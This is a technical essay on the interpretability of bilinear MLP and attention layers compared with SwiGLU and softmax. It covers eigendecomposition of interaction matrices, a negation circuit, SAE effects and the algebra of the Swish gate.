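The workshop paper also describes a one-layer transformer with softmax attention, a bilinear layer and 22 million parameters, trained on TinyStories. Because the model has only one layer and no normalisation, each token in the vocabulary has an input direction given by the embedding and an output direction given by the unembedding. Pearce and colleagues could therefore look for pairs of tokens that raise the score of a third, where one token in the pair arrives through an attention head and the other directly.

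In one head, 99 of the 100 largest weights for the quotation mark paired a verb of speaking, such as "say" or "whisper", with a comma or a colon. In principle, a bilinear layer can also correct the mistake that Elhage and colleagues predicted for attention-only models, because it can make "mind" more likely after "keep" and "in" without making it more likely after "keep" and "at".

There are too many pairs to read, so the researchers used eigenvectors for an overview. They began with the output direction for "swim" and mostly found grammatical patterns that suit any verb. After they subtracted the average direction of nine other verbs, such as "run" and "climb", the eigenvectors became more specific. One positive eigenvector responds to aquatic animals as sentence subjects. A negative one responds to water that people don't usually swim in, such as rain, puddles and baths. The strongest negative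 eigenvector suppresses "swim" when words related to swimming have already appeared. The researchers saw the same pattern for other output tokens. They suggest that it cancels crude word associations written by the attention heads, so that the MLP can replace them with better predictions.

The top positive eigenvector responds both to phrases like "love to" and to text about putting on clothes, because "swim" is also the start of "swimsuit". An algebraically exact component can therefore combine two unrelated reasons for predicting the same word. The first attempt with "swim" also shows how much the results depend on the output direction, which a person had to choose and then adjust.

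### The sentiment-negation circuit

In a deeper model, the middle layers affect later layers as well as the final output, so the unembedding no longer supplies all the directions of interest. Pearce and colleagues therefore trained SAEs on the MLP inputs and outputs of a 6-layer, 33-million-parameter model with softmax attention and bilinear MLPs, which they had trained on TinyStories. With SAE features for both the inputs and outputs of a layer, they could rewrite its weights as interactions between features. For output direction u, the product of two input features with directions f and g has weight 2fᵀQg.

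Pearce and colleagues found two output features of layer 4 that point in nearly opposite directions (cosine similarity −0.975). Both are active on negation words such as "not", "never" and "wasn't". One raises the probability of positive words, such as "good" or "safe", and the other raises the probability of negative words, such as "bad" or "sad". They call the first one *not-good* because it leads the model to continue "not" with "good".

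The largest interactions behind the not-good feature are between two groups of input features. One group makes negative words more likely, and the other marks negation. These interactions are strong and positive, while features within the same group barely interact, so the output feature becomes active only when both groups are present. If the story so far makes "bad" likely and the current token is "not", the layer shifts the prediction towards "good".

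A trained language model computes its not-good feature with the same kind of AND gate as the two-input example. The feature's interaction matrix has two outlying eigenvalues, 0.62 and −0.66, which are nearly equal and opposite, like the +½ and −½ above. A sentiment feature on its own projects about equally onto the two eigenvectors, so the contributions cancel. When a negation feature is also active, the projection onto the positive eigenvector grows and the output rises.

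Pearce and colleagues then computed the feature's activation from these two eigenvectors alone and compared it with the real activation. The correlation was 0.66 over all inputs and 0.76 over inputs on which the feature was active. A straight-line fit using only these two of the 512 directions would therefore account for about 44% and 58% of the variance, respectively.

The circuit is the best-known result of this work, and Pearce and colleagues say they cherry-picked it. They don't report how many features they examined before finding one this clear, so the example isn't evidence of how common such circuits are. They also report no experiment in which they removed the circuit and checked whether the model still flipped its predictions. Among the three grades of transfer, the original finding belongs to structure. Before looking for the same mechanism in a SwiGLU model, researchers would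 have to establish by intervention that the bilinear model uses it.

### Low-rank features at three sizes

The stronger evidence is statistical and covers many features. Pearce and colleagues approximated the SAE output features of a layer about two thirds of the way through each of three models with softmax attention and bilinear layers.

| Parameters | Layers | Training text |
|---|---|---|
| 33 million | 6 | TinyStories |
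| 162 million | 12 | FineWeb (web pages) |
| 335 million | 16 | FineWeb |

For each feature, they computed the correlation between its actual activation and the value computed from its top eigenvectors, using only inputs where the feature was active. The correlation averaged around 0.65 with a single eigenvector and rose steadily as more were added. With two eigenvectors, most features had correlations above 0.75, and low correlations occurred mainly among features that were only ever weakly active.

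So the negation feature, at 0.76, is fairly typical in how well two eigenvectors approximate it, though its meaning is unusually clear. The pattern also held after a tenfold increase in size and a change from children's stories to web text, which is some evidence that it transfers across scale when the architecture stays the same. Pearce and colleagues conclude that weight-based interpretability is viable even for large language models. This conclusion goes well beyond their evidence, since their largest model has about a third of a billion parameters.

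Counting only active inputs also leaves out false positives, where the eigenvectors predict a high activation but the feature is inactive. Pearce and colleagues report that correlations are generally lower for inactive features, where they say noise dominates. Replacing the layer with its top eigenvectors would require accurate predictions in those cases too.

A more serious problem appeared when Pearce and colleagues trained five SAEs on the output of the same layer of the 335-million-parameter model, each for twice as long as the one before. They approximated the features of every SAE with two eigenvectors.

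| Relative training time | Normalised reconstruction error | Mean correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| 2 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| 4 | 0.16 | 0.42 |
| 8 | 0.15 | 0.52 |
| 16 | 0.15 | 0.59 |

The five SAEs are almost equally good by the usual measure, but the weights look far simpler through the last one than through the first. The layer and its tensor are the same in each case, and only the output directions differ. In the less-trained SAEs, the correlations formed separate low and high clusters, and longer training moved features from the low cluster to the high one.

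Pearce and colleagues describe this as a hidden transition near convergence. If so, well-trained SAEs find the directions that the layer computes, each from a few interactions, and the correlation could test dictionary quality in a way that reconstruction error doesn't. Such a test is appealing because it uses the weights to check a method that otherwise relies on activations. But the correlation was still rising at the last doubling, and five points are too few to show where it would level off. Its dependence on SAE training also means that "most features are low-rank" describes a layer together with a particular dictionary. A comparison between bilinear models would have to hold SAE training constant, or differences between dictionaries could be mistaken for differences between models.

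This dependence weakens the claim that the method works without data. The eigendecomposition uses none, but in a deep model the output directions come from an SAE trained on activations from a particular body of text. If a behaviour never occurs in that text, the SAE's dictionary may have no direction for it, and researchers won't think to decompose it. HOSVD avoids this problem, but Pearce and colleagues demonstrated it only on digits.

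### When eigenvectors are the wrong parts

Even with a good output direction, the eigenvectors may not match the features the computation uses, because eigenvectors have to be orthogonal and features in superposition are not. Suppose an output is the sum of the squared activations of two input features with unit directions a and b, so that Q = aaᵀ + bbᵀ. If a and b are 60 degrees apart, the eigenvectors lie along a + b, with eigenvalue 1.5, and a − b, with eigenvalue 0.5. This decomposition reproduces Q exactly but recovers neither a nor b. If a and b are at right angles, the two eigenvalues are equal, so any pair of perpendicular directions in the same plane is equally valid.

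Pearce and colleagues avoided this problem in the negation circuit because SAEs on the input side had already supplied interpretable directions. They projected those directions onto the two eigenvectors to see which features each eigenvector combined.

Squaring also makes eigenvectors ambiguous. An eigenvector's positive and negative ends produce the same output, so training can store a different pattern at each. In the workshop paper, Pearce and colleagues found an eigenvector for the digit 1 whose two ends matched 1s with different slants. They expect more of this in language models, where only a few features are active at a time, so unrelated patterns can share an eigenvector without often interfering. If every digit filled only one quarter of its image, they write, a single eigenvector could hold four unrelated patterns, one for each quarter. They propose applying sparse dictionary learning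 to the tensor, which would relax the orthogonality requirement.

A theoretical argument suggests that at least some trained layers should divide into clean parts. Nema, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Disentanglement in Bilinear MLPs via Architectural Inductive Bias*, consider a matrix Q, written as a product of two factors, that gradient descent moves towards a target matrix. If c_i is the current strength of the target's i-th component and s_i its final strength, then

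dc_i/dt = −(a_i² + b_i²)(c_i − s_i)

where a_i and b_i measure how much of each factor already lies along that component. No other component appears in the equation, so each one grows or shrinks independently. If this held in practice, a developer could remove one component without disturbing the rest, which is the application that interests Nema and colleagues.

The derivation assumes that the learned matrix is already aligned with the target's components. The stated justification is that initial weights are small in practice. The derivation also assumes that Q is trained directly against a known target. In a language model, Q is trained on the text only indirectly, through all the other layers, and each layer's target changes as the others learn. The argument therefore fits one-layer networks trained on arithmetic much better than layer 4 of a six-layer transformer.

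### Which steps need a bilinear layer

A SwiGLU layer has no interaction matrix, but like any smooth layer it has a matrix of second derivatives of its output along u. This matrix is 2Q for every input in a bilinear layer, but changes with x in a SwiGLU layer. The eigenvectors for a SwiGLU layer therefore describe its behaviour near one input and can differ for the next token.

Researchers can avoid analyzing the weights if there are few enough inputs to run the model on all of them. Nema and colleagues trained networks on arithmetic modulo 97, where each input is a pair of numbers. They ran their ReLU and gated networks on all 9,409 pairs and recorded the score of each possible answer, which gave one 97-by-97 matrix per answer. This method works on any architecture, but for pairs of tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 it would take 2.5 billion runs and still ignore the rest of the text.

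Researchers can also run the eigendecomposition on a gated layer's weights as though the gate were absent. Abohwo and Mosen (2025), in *Preserving Bilinear Weight Spectra with a Signed and Shrunk Quadratic Activation Function*, did this on MNIST with an activation function they designed for the purpose. The most important eigenvectors had a cosine similarity of at least 0.95 with those of a bilinear network. However, their function keeps the sign of the gate, turning 2 into about 1 and −2 into about −1, whereas Swish turns −2 into about −0.24. Their result shows that some activation functions leave the eigenvectors readable, but it is little evidence that Swish does.

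Two other approaches bring the quadratic form to models that lack one. Pearce and colleagues fine-tuned the 1.1-billion-parameter TinyLlama until its SwiGLU layers became bilinear. *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds* (2026) instead puts the quadratic form in an autoencoder, so the model under study can be of any type. The autoencoder's interpretable parts describe the model's activations, not the weights that produced them, and the paper leaves causal tests of those parts to future work.

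Sorted by what they require, the steps behind the findings are as follows.

| Step | Does it need a bilinear layer? |
|---|---|
| Choosing an output direction from the unembedding or an SAE | No |
| Computing one interaction matrix that is valid for all inputs | Yes |
| Reading the weight between two input features and an output feature | Yes. Other models need transcoders or gradients, which only approximate it. |
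| Splitting the output exactly into eigenvector terms | Yes. On SwiGLU weights the calculation runs, but the terms no longer add up to the output. |
| HOSVD of a layer | Yes |
| Bounding the error from dropped eigenvectors on all inputs | Yes |
| Designing an adversarial mask from the weights | Yes, but anyone can then add the mask to the inputs of another model. |
| Tabulating outputs for every pair of inputs | No, but it is practical only for small sets of inputs. |
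| Finding the texts on which a feature is active | No |
| Switching off a feature during a run to test a circuit | No |

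## Does the Swish gate change what an MLP computes?

Swish acts on only one branch of a SwiGLU layer, but this makes most of the weight analysis inexact. If Swish were close to a straight line over the values that gates usually take, the eigenvectors of a SwiGLU layer's weights would still roughly describe the layer. How close it is depends on the size of the gate values, and how much the curvature of Swish matters can be measured in trained models.

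### Half a bilinear unit plus an even term

The derivation below is elementary and does not come from any of the papers discussed here. Swish(z) equals z·σ(z), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is the sigmoid, which rises from 0 to 1. Since σ(z) = ½ + ½ tanh(z/2),

Swish(z) = z/2 + (z/2)·tanh(z/2)

A hidden unit with gate value g and linear-branch value r therefore outputs

Swish(g)·r = ½gr + ½g·tanh(g/2)·r

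The term ½gr is half of what a bilinear unit would output, and D can make up for the factor of ½. The remaining term is even in g, so it stays the same when g becomes −g, because g and tanh(g/2) both change sign. Its size is tanh(|g|/2) times that of ½gr, as the table shows for r = 1.

| Gate value | SwiGLU output | Bilinear half | Even term | Even term as a share of the bilinear half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
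| −4 | −0.07 | −2 | +1.93 | 96% |
| −1 | −0.27 | −0.5 | +0.23 | 46% |
| −0.5 | −0.19 | −0.25 | +0.06 | 24% |
| 0.5 | 0.31 | 0.25 | +0.06 | 24% |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.5 | +0.23 | 46% |
| 4 | 3.93 | 2 | +1.93 | 96% |

No single bilinear unit matches a SwiGLU unit across all gate values. When all the gate values are small, a SwiGLU layer is close to a bilinear layer at half strength. When a unit's gate is strongly positive, the even term doubles the bilinear half, so the unit acts like a bilinear unit at full strength. When the gate is strongly negative, the even term cancels the bilinear half and the unit is off.

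Because of the even term, the two branches are no longer interchangeable. A bilinear unit outputs −2 whether the gate is 2 and the linear branch is −1 or the values are swapped. With Swish, the first case gives −1 from the bilinear half and −0.76 from the even term, so the unit outputs −1.76. Swapping the values leaves the bilinear half at −1 but changes the even term to +0.46, so the output is −0.54.

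The eigendecomposition depends on L and R being interchangeable. In a bilinear layer, swapping a unit's rows of L and R leaves the output unchanged, so the interaction matrix Q can be replaced by its symmetric part without affecting the output. In a SwiGLU layer, the same swap changes the output but not the symmetric part of Q, which therefore doesn't record which row is the gate.

It also discards the gate's scale. Multiplying a unit's row of L by ten and dividing its row of R by ten doesn't change a bilinear unit's output or Q, but it makes a SwiGLU unit's gate switch more sharply. If both branches start at 1, the rescaling changes the unit's output from 0.73 to 1.00. If the gate branch starts at −1 instead, the output changes from −0.27 to almost exactly zero. Many different SwiGLU layers therefore share the same interaction matrices.

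A SwiGLU unit's output still has the same sign as that of a bilinear unit with the same weights, because Swish only scales the bilinear output by σ(g), which is always positive. An eigenvector analysis that ignores Swish therefore gets the direction of each unit's effect right but greatly overstates the effect of units with negative gates.

### Storing opposites along one direction

Riggs's claim that gated layers favour storing opposites along one direction applies only to the linear branch of a SwiGLU unit. If the gate's input is 2, changing the linear branch from 1 to −1 flips the output from 1.76 to −1.76. If the linear branch is 1, changing the gate's input from 2 to −2 only takes the output from 1.76 to −0.24. To store singular and plural in one unit, a bilinear model could read the distinction with either branch, but a SwiGLU model has to read it with the linear branch and use the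 gate for something else, such as whether a noun is likely to come next.

Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, chose six hidden units (often called neurons) for close study in OLMo-7B, an open SwiGLU model. They recorded each unit's strongest positive and negative activations over 20 million tokens of the model's training text. In four of the six, the strongest activation was five to six times as large as the strongest one of the opposite sign. The larger activation was often easier to interpret.

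One of the other two units does seem to store opposites. Its gate opens when the model is not yet predicting the word "when". The unit then promotes "when" if the model is predicting words related to time, and suppresses it further if not. The strongest activations were −6.14 for promotion and 2.67 for suppression.

Riggs is therefore right about what gated units can do, but most of these six units mainly used one sign. The six are weak evidence about SwiGLU models in general, because Gerstner and Schütze picked units in the last few layers that they expected to be interpretable. The clearest case of stored opposites comes from a bilinear model, in which Pearce and colleagues found *not-good* and *not-bad* features pointing in nearly opposite directions. Those are SAE features, which can combine many hidden units, so they are hard to compare with the six individual units. Counting such opposed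 pairs in a bilinear and a SwiGLU model trained on the same text would test Riggs's claim more directly.

### Loss with and without Swish

The usual argument that Swish is a minor detail relies on loss, the average negative log-probability a model gives to the token that comes next. Shazeer (2020) found that bilinear layers performed slightly worse than SwiGLU. Pearce and colleagues repeated the comparison with six-layer models of about 30 million parameters trained on TinyStories, and included ReGLU, a gated layer that uses ReLU instead of Swish.

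| Held constant | Bilinear | ReGLU | SwiGLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes through the data | 1.337 | 1.332 | 1.321 |
| Training time | 1.337 | 1.337 | 1.336 |

With equal data, SwiGLU's advantage of 0.016 means it gives the correct token about 1.6% more probability on average (geometric mean). It reached the bilinear model's final loss in 6% fewer passes through the data. The advantage does not seem to come mainly from switching units off, because ReLU does that completely and ReGLU gained only 0.005 over the bilinear layer. But these differences are small, and Pearce and colleagues don't report how much they vary between training runs.

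Pearce and colleagues acknowledge that the tie at equal training time depends partly on the code, because a faster implementation of either layer would break it. They also report that the pattern held at every size they tried. Riggs has since trained tensor transformers with about 500 million parameters, in which the attention differs as well as the MLP.

Small differences can grow with scale. *Training nGPT* (2026) compares SwiGLU with squared ReLU in models of up to 30 billion parameters, using a transformer variant that keeps its vectors at unit length. Since ReLU(z)² = ReLU(z)·z, a squared ReLU unit is a ReGLU unit whose two maps are identical, and its output is also quadratic whenever the unit is on. SwiGLU's lead grew to 1% of training loss. The paper estimates that this could make pretraining 20 to 25% faster, although SwiGLU ran up to 5% slower. The paper did not test bilinear layers,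 but its results give a reason not to assume that a near-tie at 30 million parameters would hold at 30 billion.

The faster training that Lyu and colleagues found in gated networks comes from the linear branch, so it doesn't favour SwiGLU over bilinear layers. Their analysis uses a matrix K whose entry K_ij measures how much a training step on example i changes the network's output on example j. They show that adding a linear branch multiplies each entry by the similarity between the two inputs:

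K_ij (gated) ≈ K_ij (ungated) · (x_i · x_j)/d

Suppose two examples have inputs with a cosine similarity of 0.5, and their gradients in the ungated network have a similarity of 0.8. In the gated network, their gradients have a similarity of 0.4, so training on one example interferes less with the other. Lyu and colleagues compare gated layers with ungated ones, such as SwiGLU with a plain Swish layer, so their experiments can't explain why SwiGLU does slightly better than a bilinear layer.

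They also find that ungated networks can learn faster than gated ones at first but fall behind later. If one gated layer can overtake another in the same way, comparing them after a short training run may give the wrong ranking.

### Removing Swish from a trained model

Pearce and colleagues also converted a model that someone else had already trained, the 1.1-billion-parameter TinyLlama. They used a version of Swish with an adjustable parameter β:

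Swish_β(z) = z·σ(βz) = z/2 + (z/2)·tanh(βz/2)

With β = 1, this is the ordinary Swish. As β falls to zero, the even term disappears and only the bilinear half remains. The researchers lowered β steadily from 1 to 0 over 120 million tokens of web text, then trained the resulting bilinear model on 280 million more. TinyLlama's original training text was different, so they also trained a control on the same 400 million tokens without changing Swish.

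The converted model ended with a loss about 0.05 higher than the control's, and the gap was still shrinking. TinyLlama was originally trained on 3 trillion tokens, and the conversion used about 0.013% as many. Pearce and colleagues had the computing power to try only one schedule, and they expect a better schedule and longer training to narrow the gap. This result is the best evidence that Swish matters little, because the model has over a billion parameters and was originally trained with Swish.

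The TinyLlama conversion shows that training can find a good bilinear model from the original weights with little extra text. The original may still have worked differently, so the experiment doesn't establish the claim in its heading, "Your transformer is secretly bilinear". Setting Swish's β to zero changes the output of a unit with a gate value of −4 from −0.07 to −2 times the linear branch, so the weights have to adjust where such values are common. A simple test of how bilinear TinyLlama already was would be to set β to zero without any training and measure the loss.

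Quadratic behaviour appears in an unconverted model. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) examines massive activations, which are extremely large values in a few coordinates of the residual stream at certain tokens. For those tokens, the paper approximates the SwiGLU layers of Llama 2 7B by quadratic forms, one for each output coordinate, and computes their eigenvalues. Coordinates with massive activations have quadratic forms with an unusually large eigenvalue λ. When a token's vector x points along the matching eigenvector s, the layer's output in that coordinate is close to λ(s · x)², which can be very large. Few coordinates have such large eigenvalues, which would explain why so few have massive activations.

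This is close to the analysis that Pearce and colleagues developed for bilinear layers, applied to a full-scale model with 7 billion parameters. It might work there because Swish passes on 98% of its input at a gate value of 4, so a layer is nearly bilinear if the gates that matter are all strongly positive. However, massive activations occur at few tokens, and the approximation may fail at the others.

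Massive activations may also have little to do with gating. *Bug or Feature²* (2026) reports similar spikes in ungated MLPs and concludes that they are a general property of transformer language models. The observation comes from work on squared activation functions in a very small GPT model. Those functions also make a layer's output grow quadratically, so the result may only mean that an MLP can produce spikes without a gate.

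### How trained SwiGLU models use the gate

Gerstner and Schütze also classified every hidden unit in 12 models by comparing its three weight vectors: the gate's row, the linear branch's row and the output column. They counted two vectors as similar if their cosine similarity was above 0.5 or below −0.5. When the output column is similar to the linear branch's row, the unit strengthens the direction it reads if the similarity is positive (enrichment) and weakens it if the similarity is negative (depletion). If the gate's row points in a different direction, the effect is conditional on what the gate reads. For example, the linear branch might read the prediction "review" while the gate detects whether a verb is likely to come next.

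OLMo-7B has 352,256 hidden units, which divide as follows.

| Class | What the output column resembles | Share of units |
|---|---|---|
| Orthogonal output | Neither row | 54.6% |
| Conditional enrichment | Linear branch, same sign | 34.7% |
| Proportional change | Gate | 6.8% |
| Conditional depletion | Linear branch, opposite sign | 3.5% |
| Depletion | Both rows, opposite sign to the linear branch | 0.2% |
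| Enrichment | Both rows, same sign as the linear branch | 0.1% |

In a bilinear layer, conditional enrichment, conditional depletion and proportional change would be the same class. Swapping the gate's row with the linear branch's row turns conditional enrichment into proportional change. Reversing the signs of the gate's row and the output column turns it into conditional depletion. Neither operation changes what a bilinear unit computes. In OLMo-7B, the output column resembles only the linear branch's row in 38% of units and only the gate's row in 7%. These shares would be about equal if the model used its two branches alike. Among units where the output column resembles only the linear branch's row, positive similarity is about ten times as common as negative. Gerstner and Schütze don't make this comparison, but their counts are good evidence that training gives the two branches different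 roles.

They also found that the gate's row and the linear branch's row are nearly at right angles in most units, as in the AND gate described earlier. Both rows often detect the same concept, which Gerstner and Schütze call double checking. For example, rows along (1, 0) and (0, 1) each have a cosine similarity of about 0.7 with a concept along (1, 1). The unit responds strongly only if both coordinates are positive, so it detects the concept more precisely than a single row would.

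Swish makes double checking more reliable because it shrinks a unit's output when both inputs are negative. For the inputs (2, 2) and (−2, −2), a SwiGLU unit outputs 3.52 and 0.48, whereas a bilinear unit outputs 4 for both. A bilinear model would need biases or other units to cancel the false positive on (−2, −2). It might do so easily, but the same mechanism would probably be spread over more parts of the model.

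The 12 models come from six families and have 0.5 to 9 billion parameters. In all of them, conditional enrichment dominates the early-middle layers, and the last layers shift towards depletion. This includes the two Gemma models, which use GELU instead of Swish on the gate. Earlier studies of GPT-2 and OPT, which have ungated MLPs, found depletion or similar behaviour mostly in early layers. That finding apparently did not transfer to gated models, which supports Riggs's view that GPT-2 is a poor stand-in for current models. But GPT-2 and OPT are older and differ in other ways, and none of the 12 gated models is bilinear.

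Many researchers treat Swish as a smooth ReLU and ignore its small negative values. Those values visibly affect one of the six units that Gerstner and Schütze studied closely. The unit usually removes the prediction "again", but when "again" is only weakly present, the gate is slightly negative and the unit reinforces the prediction instead. Gerstner and Schütze did not switch the unit off to test this explanation.

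In *Negative Pre-activations Differentiate Syntax*, Kong, Ning and colleagues (2025) intervened on Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen3 8B. They measured how far the distribution of each gate's values before Swish was from a bell curve. In each layer, they selected the 1% of units furthest from a bell curve and set their negative gate values to zero. Swish never goes below about −0.28, so the intervention removes only small numbers.

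Treating the most irregular units this way did disproportionate damage. Perplexity (the exponential of the loss) doubled in Llama and Mistral when the researchers treated 2% of units, and in Qwen when they treated 5%. Treating random units had much less effect. To match the damage from the most irregular 1%, they had to treat about 20% of the least irregular units in Qwen, 35% in Llama and 50% in Mistral.

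The two interventions also damaged different abilities. With perplexity matched, only the intervention on the irregular units greatly lowered scores on two tests where a model must prefer a grammatical sentence to a slightly altered, ungrammatical version. In Llama, the extra errors were on words such as determiners and auxiliaries rather than on nouns and verbs. On eight tests of reasoning and general knowledge, intervening on the irregular units raised Llama's error rate by about 4 percentage points, while intervening on the many regular units raised it by 11. Results for the other two models were broadly similar.

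This rules out treating the gate as a simple on-off switch, at least in these models, but it doesn't settle whether a bilinear layer could do the same job. Between about −1.3 and 0, Swish falls as its input falls, so a bilinear unit would preserve the same distinctions and even enlarge them. Below that range, Swish rises back towards zero as its input falls, while a bilinear unit keeps falling.

Kong and colleagues also found that in Pythia, a family of ungated models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters, larger models tended to have more irregular units, so small models may understate how much these units matter. In Llama, they found that altering the gate did the most harm in early layers, and that small errors accumulated through later ones. Errors might accumulate in the same way in a model where a bilinear approximation replaces every SwiGLU layer.

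### Similar loss, different mechanisms

Ge, Yang and Nie (2026), in *Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?*, provide an example of two models with similar loss that use their gates differently. They replaced Swish with a function they call MemGLU:

MemGLU(g) = c·tanh(g)/cosh(g)

The function peaks at g ≈ 0.88 and then falls back towards zero, so a very large gate value switches the unit off. It is odd, so reversing the gate's sign reverses the output's sign. Like a bilinear gate, it therefore has no even term, but it is bounded, which a bilinear gate is not.

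Ge and colleagues trained pairs of models, one with MemGLU and one with SwiGLU, at 9 million and 30 million parameters. Both models in a pair had the same starting weights and data. Averaged over three runs, MemGLU's loss was 0.11% lower than SwiGLU's at the smaller size and 0.12% higher at the larger. These models are tiny, and the smaller ones were trained on only 50 million tokens, but at this scale a model can reach about the same loss without the even term and the open-ended positive side of Swish.

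A model already trained with Swish depends on that positive side. The researchers changed how the trained SwiGLU models treated gate values above 0.88, without retraining them. Holding the gate's output at its value for 0.88 raised the loss by 0.03 in the smaller model and 0.12 in the larger. Setting it to zero raised the loss by 0.40 and 0.96. This fits the TinyLlama result, in which the model kept most of its performance because its weights could adapt while β fell.

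The models also differed in how much of their output came from large gate values. In the 30-million-parameter SwiGLU model, about 5% of gate values were above 0.88, but they accounted for 55% of the sum of squared products between the gate and linear branches. In the MemGLU model, about 4% of gate values were above 0.88, and they accounted for 9%. This limits the small-gate approximation for SwiGLU, because over half of the layer's activity, by this measure, comes from gate values at which the even term is at least 41% as large as the bilinear half.

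Loss can hide such differences because it is an average over all tokens. Suppose a model has a dedicated circuit for handling "not", the circuit matters for one token in 200, and losing it raises the loss on each of those tokens by 1. The average then rises by only 0.005, a tenth of the gap between the converted TinyLlama and its control, and small improvements on other tokens could cancel that increase. Two models can also make identical predictions from differently arranged weights, and no measure of their output would reveal the difference.

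The converted TinyLlama and its control would allow a much better test, but Pearce and colleagues compared only their losses. Because both models started from the same weights, researchers could compare each hidden unit directly with its counterpart, which is impossible for models trained separately. They could also train a single SAE on activations from both models and check whether the same features are active on the same tokens. Comparing the control with the original TinyLlama would show how much the extra training alone changes the model. If the converted model differed from the original by no more than the control did, removing Swish would have left the structure intact.

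To test whether the mechanisms survive too, researchers would have to intervene, for example by switching off the same feature in both models and comparing the effects on the next token. They could also repeat Kong and colleagues' experiment in the SwiGLU control and check whether the bilinear model uses the corresponding units for grammar. A harder test would use the exact interaction matrices given by the bilinear model's weights to predict which pairs of input features drive each output feature. Researchers could then change those input features in the SwiGLU model and see whether its output features respond as predicted.

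Conversion would be a practical way to apply the eigendecomposition to existing SwiGLU models if the predictions also held in the original model. If they held only in the bilinear model, conversion would produce a substitute that is easier to analyse but doesn't explain the original. Even success would not show that the negation circuit in Pearce and colleagues' small TinyStories model has a SwiGLU counterpart, because that model was bilinear from the start. Testing this would require training a SwiGLU model of the same size on the same stories and looking for the circuit there.

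## Does softmax attention work like bilinear attention?

The formulas support Riggs's expectation that bilinear attention differs from softmax attention more than a bilinear MLP differs from a standard one. Removing softmax changes how earlier tokens compete for attention, allows negative weights, and limits how much a head can look up in a long text.

A bilinear attention head has two pairs of query and key matrices, which give two scores, s_ij and t_ij, for each pair of positions. The attention weight is their product:

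A_ij = s_ij t_ij = (W_Q x_i · W_K x_j)(W_Q′ x_i · W_K′ x_j)

The rest of the head works as in softmax attention. The weight is quadratic in both x_i and x_j, and the value is linear in x_j, so the output is a polynomial of degree five. In the simplest variant, the two pairs of matrices are identical, so the weight is s_ij².

### Competition between positions

Suppose three earlier tokens have scores of 3, 1 and −3. Softmax gives them weights of about 0.88, 0.12 and 0.00, while squaring gives 9, 1 and 9. Squaring therefore gives the token with score −3 the same weight as the one with score 3, while softmax gives it almost none.

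Adding a fourth token with a score of 3 lowers the first token's softmax weight from 0.88 to 0.47 but leaves its squared weight at 9. In a bilinear head, an earlier token's contribution depends only on that token and the current one, so a researcher can calculate it without knowing the rest of the text. However, the weights in a bilinear head have no fixed total, so repeating the whole text doubles the head's output, while a softmax average stays the same.

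Softmax also makes it easier for a head to concentrate on one token. Suppose one token has a score of 8 and 1,000 others have scores of 1. Softmax gives the first token 52% of the weight, and squaring gives it 6%. If training doubles every score, the first token's share rises to 99.9% with softmax but stays at 6% with squaring, because all the squares grow by the same factor. A squared head can only concentrate by pushing the irrelevant scores close to zero, whereas a softmax head only has to keep them well below the highest score.

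This would explain the denser attention patterns that Riggs mentions in *If you're interpreting less than 1B parameter models*, though he gives no figures. A head with two separate score matrices can concentrate its attention more than a head that squares a single score matrix, because its weight is close to zero if either score is.

### Negative weights in a toy language

The bilinear weight is negative when s_ij and t_ij have opposite signs. In 2026 Riggs trained a two-layer attention-only model with bilinear attention on an artificial language, so that he would know in advance which rules the model had to learn. Some rules set the probability of each next word given the current one. For example, after "alice" the next word is "sees" 70% of the time, "helps" 20% and "finds" 10%. Four other rules are skip-trigrams like those Elhage and colleagues described. In one, "at" follows "big" if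 "beach" appeared shortly before.

Riggs found two of the four skip-trigrams as positive entries in the model's query-key weights and the other two as negative entries. The negative ones still raise the probability of the right word because the matching output weights are also negative, so the signs cancel.

A softmax head can't reverse the effect of its OV part. If the OV part lowers the score of "at" when the head attends to "beach", no query-key score can make the head raise "at" instead. A very negative query-key score brings the attention weight close to zero, which almost removes the effect.

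Researchers used to softmax models would therefore misread a bilinear head. In a softmax head, a token with a strongly negative query-key entry gets almost no weight. In a bilinear head, such a token may have a large effect, and the output weights determine whether it raises or lowers a prediction. Reversing the signs of W_Q and W_O together doesn't change what a bilinear head computes, so the sign of either matrix means nothing alone. Riggs's observation comes from inspecting the weights of one very small model, and he reports no intervention, but the algebra behind it holds for any bilinear head.

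### Rank, memory and cost

Riggs also derives a limit on bilinear attention patterns. Write q and k for the first query and key, q′ and k′ for the second, and d for the head dimension. The product of the two scores can be rearranged into a single dot product:

(q_i · k_j)(q′_i · k′_j) = (q_i ⊗ q′_i) · (k_j ⊗ k′_j)

Here ⊗ multiplies every entry of one vector by every entry of the other, which gives d² numbers. The matrix of weights for all pairs of positions is therefore a product of two matrices with a shared dimension of d², so its rank is at most d², or 16,384 for a head dimension of 128. A softmax pattern, by contrast, can have full rank however long the text is.

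This bound holds before the causal mask, which sets the weights on later tokens to zero. If every score is 1, the unmasked table has rank 1. After masking, it has ones on and below the diagonal and zeros above, so its rank equals the number of tokens. So a bilinear language model can have full-rank attention patterns too.

The limit is still there, in the form of memory. Since the weights are now ordinary dot products, a head can add up its past as it goes and never compare pairs of tokens:

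S_i = Σ_{j≤i} (k_j ⊗ k′_j) v_jᵀ

The output at position i is (q_i ⊗ q′_i)ᵀ S_i, followed by W_O. The state S has d² × d entries, about 2.1 million for a head dimension of 128, and doesn't grow with the text. Bilinear attention can also be computed pair by pair without this state, but the version with the state resembles the delta layers in Kimi K3 and Qwen3-Next. Bilinear attention only adds to its state, while a delta layer fades and overwrites old content. Once the text is longer than 16,384 tokens, the bilinear head can't retrieve every earlier value separately. A softmax head stores a key and a value for each token, which takes 256 numbers per token, so it uses less memory than the bilinear state for texts shorter than 8,192 tokens and more for longer ones.

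The running sum also changes the amount of computation. For n tokens and a head dimension of d, softmax attention takes about 2n²d multiplications and the running sum takes about 2nd³, so the two are equal when n = d². In *Tensor-Transformer Variants are Surprisingly Performant*, Riggs derives the same condition but gives the crossover for a head dimension of 128 as 1,600 tokens instead of the correct 16,384. A softmax implementation that skips the masked pairs needs half as many multiplications, which moves the crossover to about 33,000 tokens. Bilinear attention would therefore save computation on very long texts but not on texts of a few thousand tokens.

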